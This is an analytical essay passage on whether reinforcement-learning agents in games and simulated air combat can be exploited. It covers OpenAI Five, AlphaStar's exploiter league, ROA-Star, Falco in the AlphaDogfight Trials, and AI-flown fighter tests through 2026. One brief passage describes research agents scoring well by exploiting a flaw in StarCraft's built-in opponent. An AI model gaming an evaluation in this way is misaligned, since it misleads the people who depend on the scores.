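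The overall win rate can't settle the matter because it depends on who played and how often. The same program would have won 99.6% of its games instead of 99.4% if the team with ten wins had stayed away, and about 87% if that team had played another thousand games and won them all. The average team played only 2.3 games, too few to develop much of a strategy, and an enemy in war might get more or fewer tries.

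Training an adversary against the fixed program, as researchers did with the robots and KataGo, would have been a much better test, but nobody appears to have done it. The cyclic adversary played about a million games against KataGo, well over a hundred times as many as the public played in the Arena. OpenAI could have produced a similar number. It was simulating about 250 years of Dota 2 a day, enough for a million 45-minute games in roughly eight hours, although an adversary for such a complicated game might need many more.

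The nearest thing to such a test is a second program, Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch in May and June 2019 to check its training method. Rerun ended up beating OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games after training with about 20% as much computation, a proportion comparable to that used in some of the attacks on KataGo. But Rerun trained only against itself, benefited from what the developers had learned from the first program, and was the stronger player in general. Its wins show that OpenAI Five was far from optimal play, but not whether a player that loses to ordinary opponents could have learned to beat it, as the adversaries in Go did.

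## AlphaStar on the public StarCraft ladder

OpenAI looked for flaws in its Dota program by letting the public play it, whereas DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the search for flaws part of training. AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, learned in a league of twelve agents, nine of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar reached the top rank of the public ladder, where players earn a rating by playing strangers. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity from its opponents there, so the ladder games are weak evidence of how it would have done against people trying to exploit it.

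StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, fighting units and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games average about ten minutes, and both sides act continuously instead of taking turns. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. No army is best against everything, so it helps to know what the opponent is building. But each side sees only the area around its own units and buildings, and has to send scouts to find out more.

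### Ten wins and a loss

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by five games to none. Both sides always played Protoss, MaNa's usual race but not TLO's.

The professionals faced a different agent in every game. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results that January, explains that the company drew the agents from the league's equilibrium mixture. Game theory's guarantee applies only to such a mixture, and here the equilibrium covered only the agents in the league. Changing agents also meant that a flaw a professional noticed in one game might be absent from the next opponent. TLO defended MaNa's play on similar grounds in a tweet that Fortune (2019) reproduced, writing that it was very hard to face an opponent that played so differently from a human, with no previous experience of it.

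Many viewers thought AlphaStar had won through speed. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional it played, and DeepMind credited its success to better decisions. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, noted that professionals reach their highest rates by repeating harmless commands, whereas AlphaStar's fastest bursts came in battles. It averaged more than 500 actions per minute for over five seconds of combat six times against MaNa. Korzekwa doubted that any professional in his sample had exceeded about 450 in combat. DeepMind later acknowledged, in a note added to its announcement, that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'.

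MaNa played an eleventh game live on the day of the announcement. This version of AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and had trained for only seven days. MaNa repeatedly flew a transport with a few units into AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army home, the transport withdrew, and the army set out again. AlphaStar never found a better response, and its army lost so much time going back and forth that MaNa built a stronger one and won.

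Korzekwa considers three explanations: AlphaStar may have struggled with the camera, trained too little, or had easily exploitable flaws all along. He thinks the first two mattered most. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as this one, and they lost 94% of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But DeepMind's internal ratings count against this view, because they put agents that used the camera above 7,000 after a week of training, close to agents that didn't use it and well above MaNa. These ratings reflect only the opponents in the league, so if none of them raided this way, the ratings could not have revealed the flaw. One game isn't enough to decide between the explanations.

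### How the league works

DeepMind had redesigned AlphaStar's training by October 2019. That month, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, described the version that played on the ladder. Every agent starts as a network trained to imitate people using 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. During later training, agents are also penalized for departing from humanlike choices. In a simplified experiment, agents that learned without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for those that used it fully.

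The twelve agents then trained for 44 days, regularly adding frozen copies of themselves to the league. By the end it contained almost 900 players. The agents had three different jobs:

- The three main agents, one for each race, learn to beat everyone, and DeepMind uses these in real matches. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% are against past main agents that they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
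- The three main exploiters play only against the main agents. If the current versions are too strong to learn from, they practice on older ones. Once an exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the imitation network.
- The six league exploiters play against past players of every kind, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares. A copy joins the league after beating every player in more than 70% of games, or when time runs out. The exploiter then has a 25% chance of starting again.

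DeepMind's October article, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the exploiters to friends who help a player improve. These friends practice particular strategies that expose the player's flaws, even if they would lose to most other people.

Agents choose past opponents by how hard they are to beat. Fictitious play would give every past opponent the same chance. In the league, agent A meets opponent B with probability

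P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The sum covers all the candidates C, and a larger p concentrates play on the hardest ones. Suppose the league has 900 players, and an agent beats 899 of them 95% of the time but always loses to one exploiter. If every opponent were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games and could ignore it with almost no effect on its average win rate. With p = 2, each ordinary opponent has a weight of 0.05², or 0.0025, and the exploiter has a weight of 1. The exploiter then accounts for about 31% of the games, so the agent has to learn to deal with it.

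This brings training much closer to worst-case strength, but only against opponents that the league has already produced. AlphaStar's exploiters also all begin by imitating people, which limits what they are likely to find. Only opponents that started from random behavior found the exploit against the simulated robots. DeepMind had little choice, given how badly agents did without human data, but its exploiters were probably better at finding attacks that a person might try than very strange ones.

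### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the exploiters by training three smaller leagues, restricted to Protoss and a single map:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues by the expected result when their equilibrium mixtures of agents play each other. A high score means that a league's agents can exploit those of other leagues without being very exploitable by them. Each type of exploiter substantially improved both figures.

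The test has two limitations. The opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full-scale league, so agents trained with league exploiters had already practiced against that kind of opponent. Also, neither figure measures how well the main agent would do against a new exploiter trained after the agent was finished. DeepMind used only the main agents on the ladder, one for each race, so the strength of the whole league's mixture would not have helped them there.

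Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents, without exploiters. Pure self-play produced an Elo rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for a half-and-half mix of self-play and weighted past opponents. But each agent's win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mix. Pure self-play had made the agent forget how to beat some of its earlier versions, which its Elo rating barely reflected.

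The full league also gives evidence of how common cycles of strength are. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three agents in which every win rate was at least 70%. About 3 million of these included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 involved main agents alone. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Someone who studied only the main agents would conclude that StarCraft is almost transitive at this level. The samples behind the spinning-top hypothesis also left out exploiters.

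### Ninety anonymous games

In the summer of 2019 AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official server, against European players who had agreed to take part. It now viewed the map through the in-game camera, and after consulting professional players, DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Vinyals and colleagues calculated ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players.

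AlphaStar was very strong but not superhuman. TLO's rating, which the researchers used to check their calculation, was about 6,336, higher than all three of AlphaStar's ratings. Therefore, unlike KataGo's record, AlphaStar's can't show that an agent can be better than every human and still have a flaw that weak players can exploit.

The players did not know which opponent was AlphaStar, but some worked it out. Scientific American reports that they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays from these accounts showed actions that would be very difficult for a person. Korzekwa adds that the suspected accounts never used control groups, the shortcuts good players use to select units. DeepMind stopped the test of a half-trained version after 50 games, while its rating was still rising. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over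 several accounts and switched between them.

Hiding AlphaStar's identity made sense for measuring ordinary strength, because people who recognize an AI may stop playing normally. But it also removed the conditions under which people find exploits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their tests "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The small number of games also made rare weaknesses easy to miss. A weakness that decided one game in a hundred would have roughly a 74% chance of never appearing in 30 games.

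### Known weaknesses

AlphaStar's best-documented weakness is to the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds armed towers next to the enemy's base in the first few minutes. The attack usually fails if the defender notices in time. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, examines the replays that DeepMind released. It reports that players at Grandmaster, the ladder's highest rank, easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as this one. The paper attributes these losses to poor scouting, which left AlphaStar unaware of what its opponent was doing.

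DeepMind had considered the cannon rush. Its January announcement mentions that agents favored the strategy early in training and later abandoned it as too risky. Vinyals and colleagues also included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies they used to test the main agents' robustness, and report that the main agents did better against these strategies as training went on. AlphaStar could sometimes defend against comparable attacks. Smithsonian Magazine shows it, playing Zerg, holding off an opponent who had built part of a base near its own. The claim also can't rest on many games, since Huang and colleagues list only three losses for AlphaStar in 14 Protoss-against-Protoss games with amateurs. The replays therefore show that the cannon rush could work, but not how reliably.

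Korzekwa describes other strange behavior in replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar. It trapped itself behind its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single well-placed enemy, and stuck to tactics that were failing. He considers these mistakes similar to the one MaNa exploited. But the players had identified the accounts themselves, and his article appeared in September, before DeepMind published the results of the final version.

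Experts also expected AlphaStar to be exploitable. David Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. MaNa said in DeepMind's October article that, as a professional, he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Neither gave an example.

The public had one more chance to play AlphaStar, this time knowingly, at the BlizzCon convention in November 2019 (Digital Trends, *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*). The results are known mainly from forum comments, which say that AlphaStar won four of five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, who was not using his own equipment. Another player reportedly won seven out of ten and had largely worked out how to beat it by the end. This would fit the pattern in Go, but it is much weaker evidence than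 the released replays, and the player may simply be very good.

### More actions per minute, weaker play

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with different limits on their actions per minute. Lower limits made the agents weaker, but doubling or removing the usual limit also reduced their Elo rating, from 1,540 to roughly 1,400. The researchers call the second result surprising and suggest that the faster agents' training may have gone more toward refining their control of individual units than toward learning a variety of strategies.

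If that explanation is right, speed can hinder training, since an agent that wins most fights through quick control is under less pressure to learn anything else. An autonomous weapon that trained mostly against slower opponents might have the same problem. However, the researchers did not test the explanation, and the result comes from the simplified setup with one race and one map.

The experiment also did not test reaction time, which the argument for autonomous weapons depends on. It varied only how many actions an agent could take. Because the limits applied throughout training, a finished agent might still benefit from being allowed to act faster. AlphaStar's bursts of speed in battle probably helped it against MaNa. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that more speed always produces a better agent, but not a reason to think that the slower side has an advantage.

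### Later StarCraft agents

As AlphaStar's training went on, its main exploiters did worse and worse against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they reimplemented AlphaStar, but concluded that the exploiters were losing their ability to find the remaining weaknesses. Either explanation could account for the decline, and one way to test them is to try better exploiters.

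ROA-Star keeps the structure of AlphaStar's league but gives most exploiters a specific strategy to try. When an exploiter restarts, it has a 50% chance of getting a human strategy that the main agent has trouble carrying out, and a 30% chance of getting one with which the main agent often wins. In the second case, the exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent and looks for flaws in the details. The other 20% of the time, it searches freely, as in AlphaStar. ROA-Star's agents also learn to predict what the opponent is hiding, and they earn a reward when scouting improves the prediction.

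Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days each on equal hardware, using only Protoss and one map. The main agent from each league then played every agent from both leagues. The copy of AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent, while ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The directed exploiters had evidently found serious weaknesses that AlphaStar's method had not fixed after ten days.

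The real AlphaStar had trained for 44 days with much more computation, so it would not necessarily have lost 99% of its games to one of these opponents. The comparison also favors ROA-Star somewhat, because its main agent had trained against the directed exploiters and the copy of AlphaStar had not. The 44% is only the worst result among the opponents available, so a new exploiter might do better.

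After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three Chinese professionals, a much better test of repeated play than DeepMind's. The players knew their opponent was an AI, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. They played in two sessions a week apart and could study replays during the breaks. Two of the three chose to be paid more for winning. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the others.

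Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that could beat ROA-Star continually. That is a reasonable reading of the totals, but ROA-Star's win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It would have won a best-of-five match against each player, so it must have won at least three of the first five games against each, and at most seven of the last fifteen against the two who finished level. The players had only 20 games each, and nobody knows whether they would have kept improving. Huang and colleagues call ROA-Star superhuman, but 32 wins in 60 games against professionals is closer to parity.

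Other successors to AlphaStar provide less evidence about exploitability. Huang and colleagues describe two of them. TStarBot-X starts its exploiters from a wider range of human play, and StarCraft Commander played about as well as professionals but without a limit on its actions. Computation is one obstacle to more thorough work, since league training has to support several exploiters for every agent that will be used. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the additional agents greatly increase the computation required.

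Much other research uses small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent, which has a well-known flaw. *AVA* (2025) explains that this opponent heads for the starting position of the agent's units and stops if they move out of range. An agent can score well by exploiting this without learning much about fighting.

The most direct test would be to freeze a finished StarCraft agent of AlphaStar's strength and train a new exploiter against it, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers have done this with weaker agents in other games, including the league-trained Street Fighter II agents that Ding describes. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested four agents for competitive Pokémon. One had won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. New exploiters, which started by imitating people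 as AlphaStar's did, learned to beat all four agents nearly 100% of the time.

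## AI fighter pilots from AlphaDogfight to the flight tests of 2026

League training moved from StarCraft to air combat in less than a year. In August 2020, Falco, a program that Heron Systems had trained in a league similar to AlphaStar's, flew a simulated F-16 against an experienced US Air Force pilot and won all five fights. AI agents have since flown real fighters in mock combat. Their developers have disclosed much less about training than Heron did, and nobody appears to have published a search for exploits against any of these agents.

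### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Falco's victory ended the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the contest to prepare for a larger program called Air Combat Evolution (ACE) and to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. It chose eight competitors: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems (which had only about 30 employees), Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

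In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator that their team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built for the contest. It used an open-source model of the F-16 and ran much faster than real time. The laboratory also supplied practice opponents, ranging from one that flew straight and level to AlphaMav0, which learned through self-play against its own past versions. Versions with higher Elo ratings were more likely to be chosen as opponents. AlphaStar's league instead favored the opponents that were hardest for the agent in training to beat. The laboratory's method offers less protection against exploits, because a specialist that beats the agent but loses to most others has a low rating and would rarely be chosen.

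Each fight was between two aircraft armed only with guns. The simulation modeled each gun as a cone extending from the aircraft's nose, 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. The cone was only about 50 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an account of the final, an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside the cone, so neither side had to decide when to fire.

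On the last day Heron beat Aurora 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin 16 to 4. Against other programs it scored 213 kills in all and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. It then faced a pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. The five fights took about ten minutes altogether. The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counts 15 valid gun attacks by Heron's Falco and none by Banger.

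### How Falco learned to fight

In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, explained how the company trained Falco. It used proximal policy optimization, the same method used to train the simulated robots and their adversaries. Falco's reward depended mainly on its angle and distance to its target. Heron had started with a different algorithm but switched in early 2020, after its agents stopped improving.

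The league contained 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that this variety made Falco robust enough to beat any opponent it met. Its record is consistent with that claim, but none of its opponents is known to have had a copy of Falco to train against. Darcey compares the league to AlphaStar's, though neither he nor Bell says whether Falco's league included exploiters.

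By the end of training, Falco had 31 years of simulated flying experience. That is only about a billion seconds, so the billions of dogfights that Aviation Week also reports were almost certainly time steps, which Darcey thought lasted a tenth of a second each.

Heron used no handwritten tactics. Darcey told Janes, a defense publisher, that Falco learned everything from handling the aircraft to choosing its tactics, and that other contractors used expert systems, which follow rules based on specialists' knowledge. However, Tech Monitor reports that Lockheed Martin's runner-up also used reinforcement learning.

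Falco adjusted its controls about ten times per second, whereas Bell thought many of its rivals adjusted theirs about fifty times. He credits the slower rate with smoother and more precise aim. When Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent flew straight at each other, both did damage, but Lockheed Martin's agent lost many of these exchanges because it let Falco slip out of its cone for fractions of a second. The two programs also differed in other ways, so their match doesn't isolate the effect of control rate. Still, the result is consistent with DeepMind's experiment in which AlphaStar became weaker when it could act more often.

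### Head-on gun attacks

Falco's most successful tactic, which Heron had not programmed, was to shoot at its opponent head-on as the two aircraft first approached each other. According to Darcey, this tactic emerged because the agents in the league became so good at conventional maneuvers that many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could win by attacking head-on at the start, and Heron selected the agents that won most. Falco could also fight conventionally. When Lockheed Martin's agent or Banger avoided the head-on pass, Falco got behind its opponent and shot from there.

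Human pilots rarely practice this attack. Air Force training rules require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head-on. In The War Zone, a Navy squadron commander explains that two pilots pointing their aircraft at each other could easily collide. They would have about three seconds to judge the other aircraft's path and distance, aim ahead of it, fire and get out of the way. The commander thinks the shot would be unlikely to hit even if the rules allowed it.

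The simulation did not enforce the rules, and both aircraft routinely broke them, according to Daniel Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed ACE. But Banger still had the habits he had learned from the rules. He told Aviation Week that he might be uncomfortable flying so close to another aircraft or taking such a shot, and that the AI would exploit this. His difficulty resembles KataGo's with rings, because his training had also left out a situation that his opponent could create. Unlike KataGo, he could notice the problem and change his tactics between fights.

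Falco's perfect information made the result more artificial than the missing rules did, since those rules would not apply in a war either. Falco received the exact position and movement of both aircraft at every moment, while a real aircraft would have to estimate its opponent's from sensors. Darcey agreed that this was a great advantage and said the aim had only been to show that people should take the technology seriously. Some simplifications favored the human side. In the last fight, both aircraft turned at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, for a long time. This would have exhausted a pilot in a real cockpit, but Banger was sitting in a chair with a virtual-reality headset on.

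Javorsek was cautious after the final. He told Verdict that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" in the simulation, and that it had sometimes behaved peculiarly. He sounds much more certain in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), a set of conference slides. One slide states that it is not debatable that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The same slide quotes Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, who say that AlphaStar defeated all competitors, although it lost about a third of its final ladder games. They infer from AlphaStar's victories that AI will dominate people in any structured contest of offense and defense.

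### Whether pilots learned to beat the agents

The trials offered a small test of whether a pilot could adapt to Falco, which did not learn between fights. Banger had watched its earlier matches, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he survived longer in each successive round as he tried to work out how it fought.

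In the fifth fight, Banger tried to exploit a known flaw in Heron's agents. The contest had a minimum altitude, called the hard deck, representing the ground. In earlier trials, the agents had flown into it almost half the time when they were on the defensive. Banger took the fight down to the hard deck, apparently hoping that Falco would do the same. But Heron had spent the months before the final eliminating this mistake, and Falco stayed above the limit and won. The fix withstood one attempt by one pilot, but KataGo's defenses also held until adversaries had time to search for new attacks.

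There appears to be no public record of pilots flying repeatedly against Falco, or against the agents that later flew real aircraft, until they found a reliable way to win or gave up. According to Verdict, DARPA said during the final that it planned to take its AI to Nellis Air Force Base so other pilots could fight it, but no results seem to be public. Heron used two virtual-reality cockpits in its office to help train its agents. It may have learned something about how people adapt, but it doesn't seem to have published anything about it.

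Ten minutes of fighting is therefore almost all the public evidence on this question. Banger had far less time against Falco than the professionals had against ROA-Star, and unlike Kellin Pelrine in Go, he had no winning games to study. His defeat is good evidence that Falco was a strong opponent at first meeting, but little evidence of how a tenth or hundredth meeting would go.

### The X-62A flies against human pilots

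ACE then moved the agents from simulation to real aircraft. Javorsek's slides show a plan to start with small drones, then move to the L-39 jet trainer and the F-16. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) announced the first close-range flights in which AI algorithms flew an F-16 against one flown by a human pilot. The AI flew the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified for experiments. The aircraft's first dogfight under AI control was in September 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

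AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in which the safety pilots on board never had to take over. The agents began with defensive maneuvers and went on to attacks and nose-to-nose passes. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* puts the closest pass at about 2,000 feet. This is four times the minimum distance in the training rules that Falco had routinely broken, so the flights did little to test Falco's head-on attack.

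The Air Force has not said who won. Frank Kendall, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024 as Secretary of the Air Force, described roughly an even fight with an experienced pilot. Sandboxx's *The Air Force’s dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* reports that he meant pilots with 2,000 to 3,000 hours of flying. An Associated Press report in Fortune said that some versions were already beating human pilots. Both accounts describe how well the AI usually fights, but neither gives the number of fights or says whether any pilot fought the same version repeatedly.

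Fortune also found no sign that China had tested such agents outside a simulator. But Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* describes a report by Chinese military researchers in which a small AI-controlled aircraft beat one that a person flew from the ground. Fortune may have meant only full-size fighters.

The most detailed criticism of the X-62A tests comes from Air Force officers. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, published by Browne, Harp and colleagues in summer 2025, explains that the AI was active only during limited parts of each flight. The AI could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the dogfight, end it safely or land. The Air Force had announced that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls at any point during Kendall's flight, but corrected this after the officers asked about it.

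During the dogfights, the human-flown aircraft continuously transmitted accurate information to the AI, which, as Browne and colleagues point out, no enemy would do. Falco's greatest advantage in the simulator therefore carried over, at least in part, to real aircraft. The tests showed that an agent trained in simulation can handle a real fighter in close combat, but not that it can find and track an opponent that is trying to hide.

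They go further and call the Air Force's near-term plans for autonomous fighters fantastical, citing poor machine perception, too little combat data and vulnerability to deception. One of their examples is KataGo, which they say lost more than 97% of its matches to amateurs. It actually lost at that rate to a program trained to beat it. The mistake does not affect their point about flaws that an opponent can exploit. But KataGo and their other examples, which include self-driving cars and IBM's Watson, do not establish how serious such flaws are in air-combat agents, and nobody has published an adversarial test of the X-62A's software.

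### The flight tests of 2026

By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The next step is combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other with radar and other sensors and fire missiles from many miles away. What each side can detect and what it believes the other is about to do matter more at such distances, and head-on gun attacks don't matter. This makes the problem more like StarCraft than like Falco's fights.

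In the United States, much of this work will use ordinary F-16s from the VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) program. DARPA (2026) announced on July 16 that an AI agent was flying one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Engineers had added a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that flights to check the equipment began in June and that the agent first took control about a month later.

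DARPA mentioned no opponent in its announcement, so these flights seem to have tested the equipment more than the tactics. The aircraft will later serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program, which is developing agents for fights beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. According to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*, the tests should expand from single aircraft to several over 12 to 24 months. James Valpiani, then the program's manager, acknowledged in the announcement that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in the confusion of a modern war.

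Saab, the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen E fighter, has already flown its own agents in scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, a November 2026 trade report based closely on Saab's account, says that an agent controlled the aircraft autonomously during the trials. Saab trained its agents for millions of flight hours in simulation, whereas Falco's 31 years amount to about 270,000 hours. The agents learned by having their actions scored against set objectives, which sounds like reinforcement learning, but Saab says only that it uses various AI techniques. The report does not mention what opponents the agents met in training or in the air.

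The uncrewed aircraft are closest to becoming weapons. The Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft and plans to fly them alongside piloted fighters. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported plans for more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first in operation by 2028. In June 2026 Anduril and General Atomics won contracts to build the first of these aircraft, and six other companies are competing to develop the software that flies them (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

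On October 26, 2026, two Anduril FQ-44A Fury aircraft flew coordinated air-combat maneuvers for the first time. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a report in a Greek aviation magazine, says they flew in formation over a test range in Nevada and practiced an engagement beyond visual range. They used Shield AI's Hivemind software. According to the magazine's AI-generated summary, an operator on the ground gave them general instructions without guiding them continuously. A trade magazine is weaker evidence than an official announcement, and it's unclear whether the aircraft had any opponent to maneuver against.

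According to the same report, the FQ-44A uses a common software architecture, which lets different companies' AI run on different aircraft. This should make it easier to replace an agent after someone finds a flaw in it. But an exploit that works against an agent in one type of aircraft might also work against the same agent in another.

### Which parts of these systems are learned

An AI-flown fighter contains a lot of conventional software. The flight-control system keeps the aircraft stable and limits what a pilot can make it do. The War Zone's squadron commander notes that a Super Hornet, the Navy's main fighter, will ignore or alter commands that might make it lose control. Engineers design such systems around the physics of the aircraft, without self-play. Other software may handle navigation, communications or rules about where the aircraft can go.

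Even tactics can be programmed as rules instead of learned. The simpler practice opponents in AlphaDogfight compared the two aircraft's positions, looked up a rule and passed the chosen heading and speed to an ordinary controller, which moved the stick and throttle. For example, if an enemy was far away and nearly straight ahead, the rule was to fly at it as fast as possible. A more advanced opponent could recognize that an enemy was closing in from behind and slow down sharply to make it overshoot.

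An enemy could also exploit that last rule by approaching from behind to make the aircraft lose speed, but the developers can spot this danger by reading the rule before anyone flies against the aircraft. Nobody could have found KataGo's ring flaw by reading its network, so the Go defeats are mainly a warning about learned tactics.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of software. EpiSci, an AlphaDogfight entrant and later a partner in ACE, used deep learning, reinforcement learning and handwritten rules in an agent that flew a simulated Chinese fighter against a pilot in a real aircraft, as The Batch reports. EpiSci could restrict the agent to behavior suitable for training beginners. Similar restrictions might block some exploits, but they can create new ones, as the rule against early passing did for KataGo.

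The table gives what is publicly known about each system.

| System | Training | Opponents in the tests | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falco, 2020 | Reinforcement learning in a league of 102 agents | Other companies' agents, the laboratory's agents and one pilot | None during a fight |
| X-62A, 2023–24 | Machine learning by several teams, details unknown | Human-flown F-16s that shared their positions | Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off |
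| VENOM F-16, 2026 | Unknown | None reported | Pilot on board monitors the AI and can switch it off |
| Gripen E, 2026 | Millions of simulated hours with various AI techniques | Unknown | Unknown |
| FQ-44A, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Operator on the ground gives general instructions |

The Air Force describes the X-62A's agents as using machine learning, and Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* presents them as a move away from rule-based systems. Edwards Air Force Base says several organizations worked on them, including EpiSci, Lockheed Martin and Shield AI. The agents were therefore probably built with a mixture of methods, but we can't tell from this whether any of them learned through self-play or a league. For the 2026 aircraft, outsiders can't even tell how much of the tactical behavior is learned. It would be wrong to assume either that these agents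 share Falco's training or that they are free of its possible flaws.

There also seems to be no public statement about who would authorize any of these agents to fire. The closest thing is a change of policy on the uncrewed aircraft that Browne and colleagues describe. In early 2023, Air Force leaders wanted these aircraft to be able to fight without a link to a human controller. By late 2024, the aircraft were to stay under tight control, within range of direct communications, and to fly home by default if they lost contact. Kendall, who explained this default, had said less than a year earlier that a side with a human in the loop would lose.

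If that policy still holds, a person could probably stop an uncrewed aircraft from shooting at the wrong target. That would not protect the aircraft from an opponent who knew how to make it turn the wrong way. The opponent might lure it into a position where it is easy to shoot down, and a human controller would have only seconds to recognize and correct the mistake.

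## What published tests of air-combat agents show about exploitability

Military developers have disclosed little about how they test their agents, but academic researchers have described many simulated agents in detail. In nearly all of their papers, they judge an agent by its win rate against opponents they chose beforehand. As of early December 2026, there appears to be only one study in which researchers froze a trained combat agent and then trained a new opponent to beat it. That study used a simulated drone swarm, and its result was inconclusive. The main gap in the evidence is that no one seems to have done such a study of a fighter aircraft.

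### How researchers train the agents

In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, Han, Cheng and Lv (2024) trained an agent without self-play, against a single opponent that followed a decision tree, a fixed set of handwritten if-then rules. The agent won 85.75% of its fights against that opponent and developed a tactic, diving and then chasing, that exploited a weakness in the rules. Exploits therefore exist in air-combat simulators, at least against simple opponents, but nobody has established how well learned agents resist them.

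Other researchers use plain self-play. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) did so in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*, using a simulator that treats each aircraft as a single point. Their agents won over 98% of fights against a target in level flight, but only 67.4% on average against agents trained with two other methods.

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022) used fictitious self-play with a much more realistic model of the F-16 in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*. One network chooses the aircraft's target roll and pitch angles, and another moves the control surfaces to reach them. Each new generation of the first network trains against the stored strategies of earlier generations and is then added to them.

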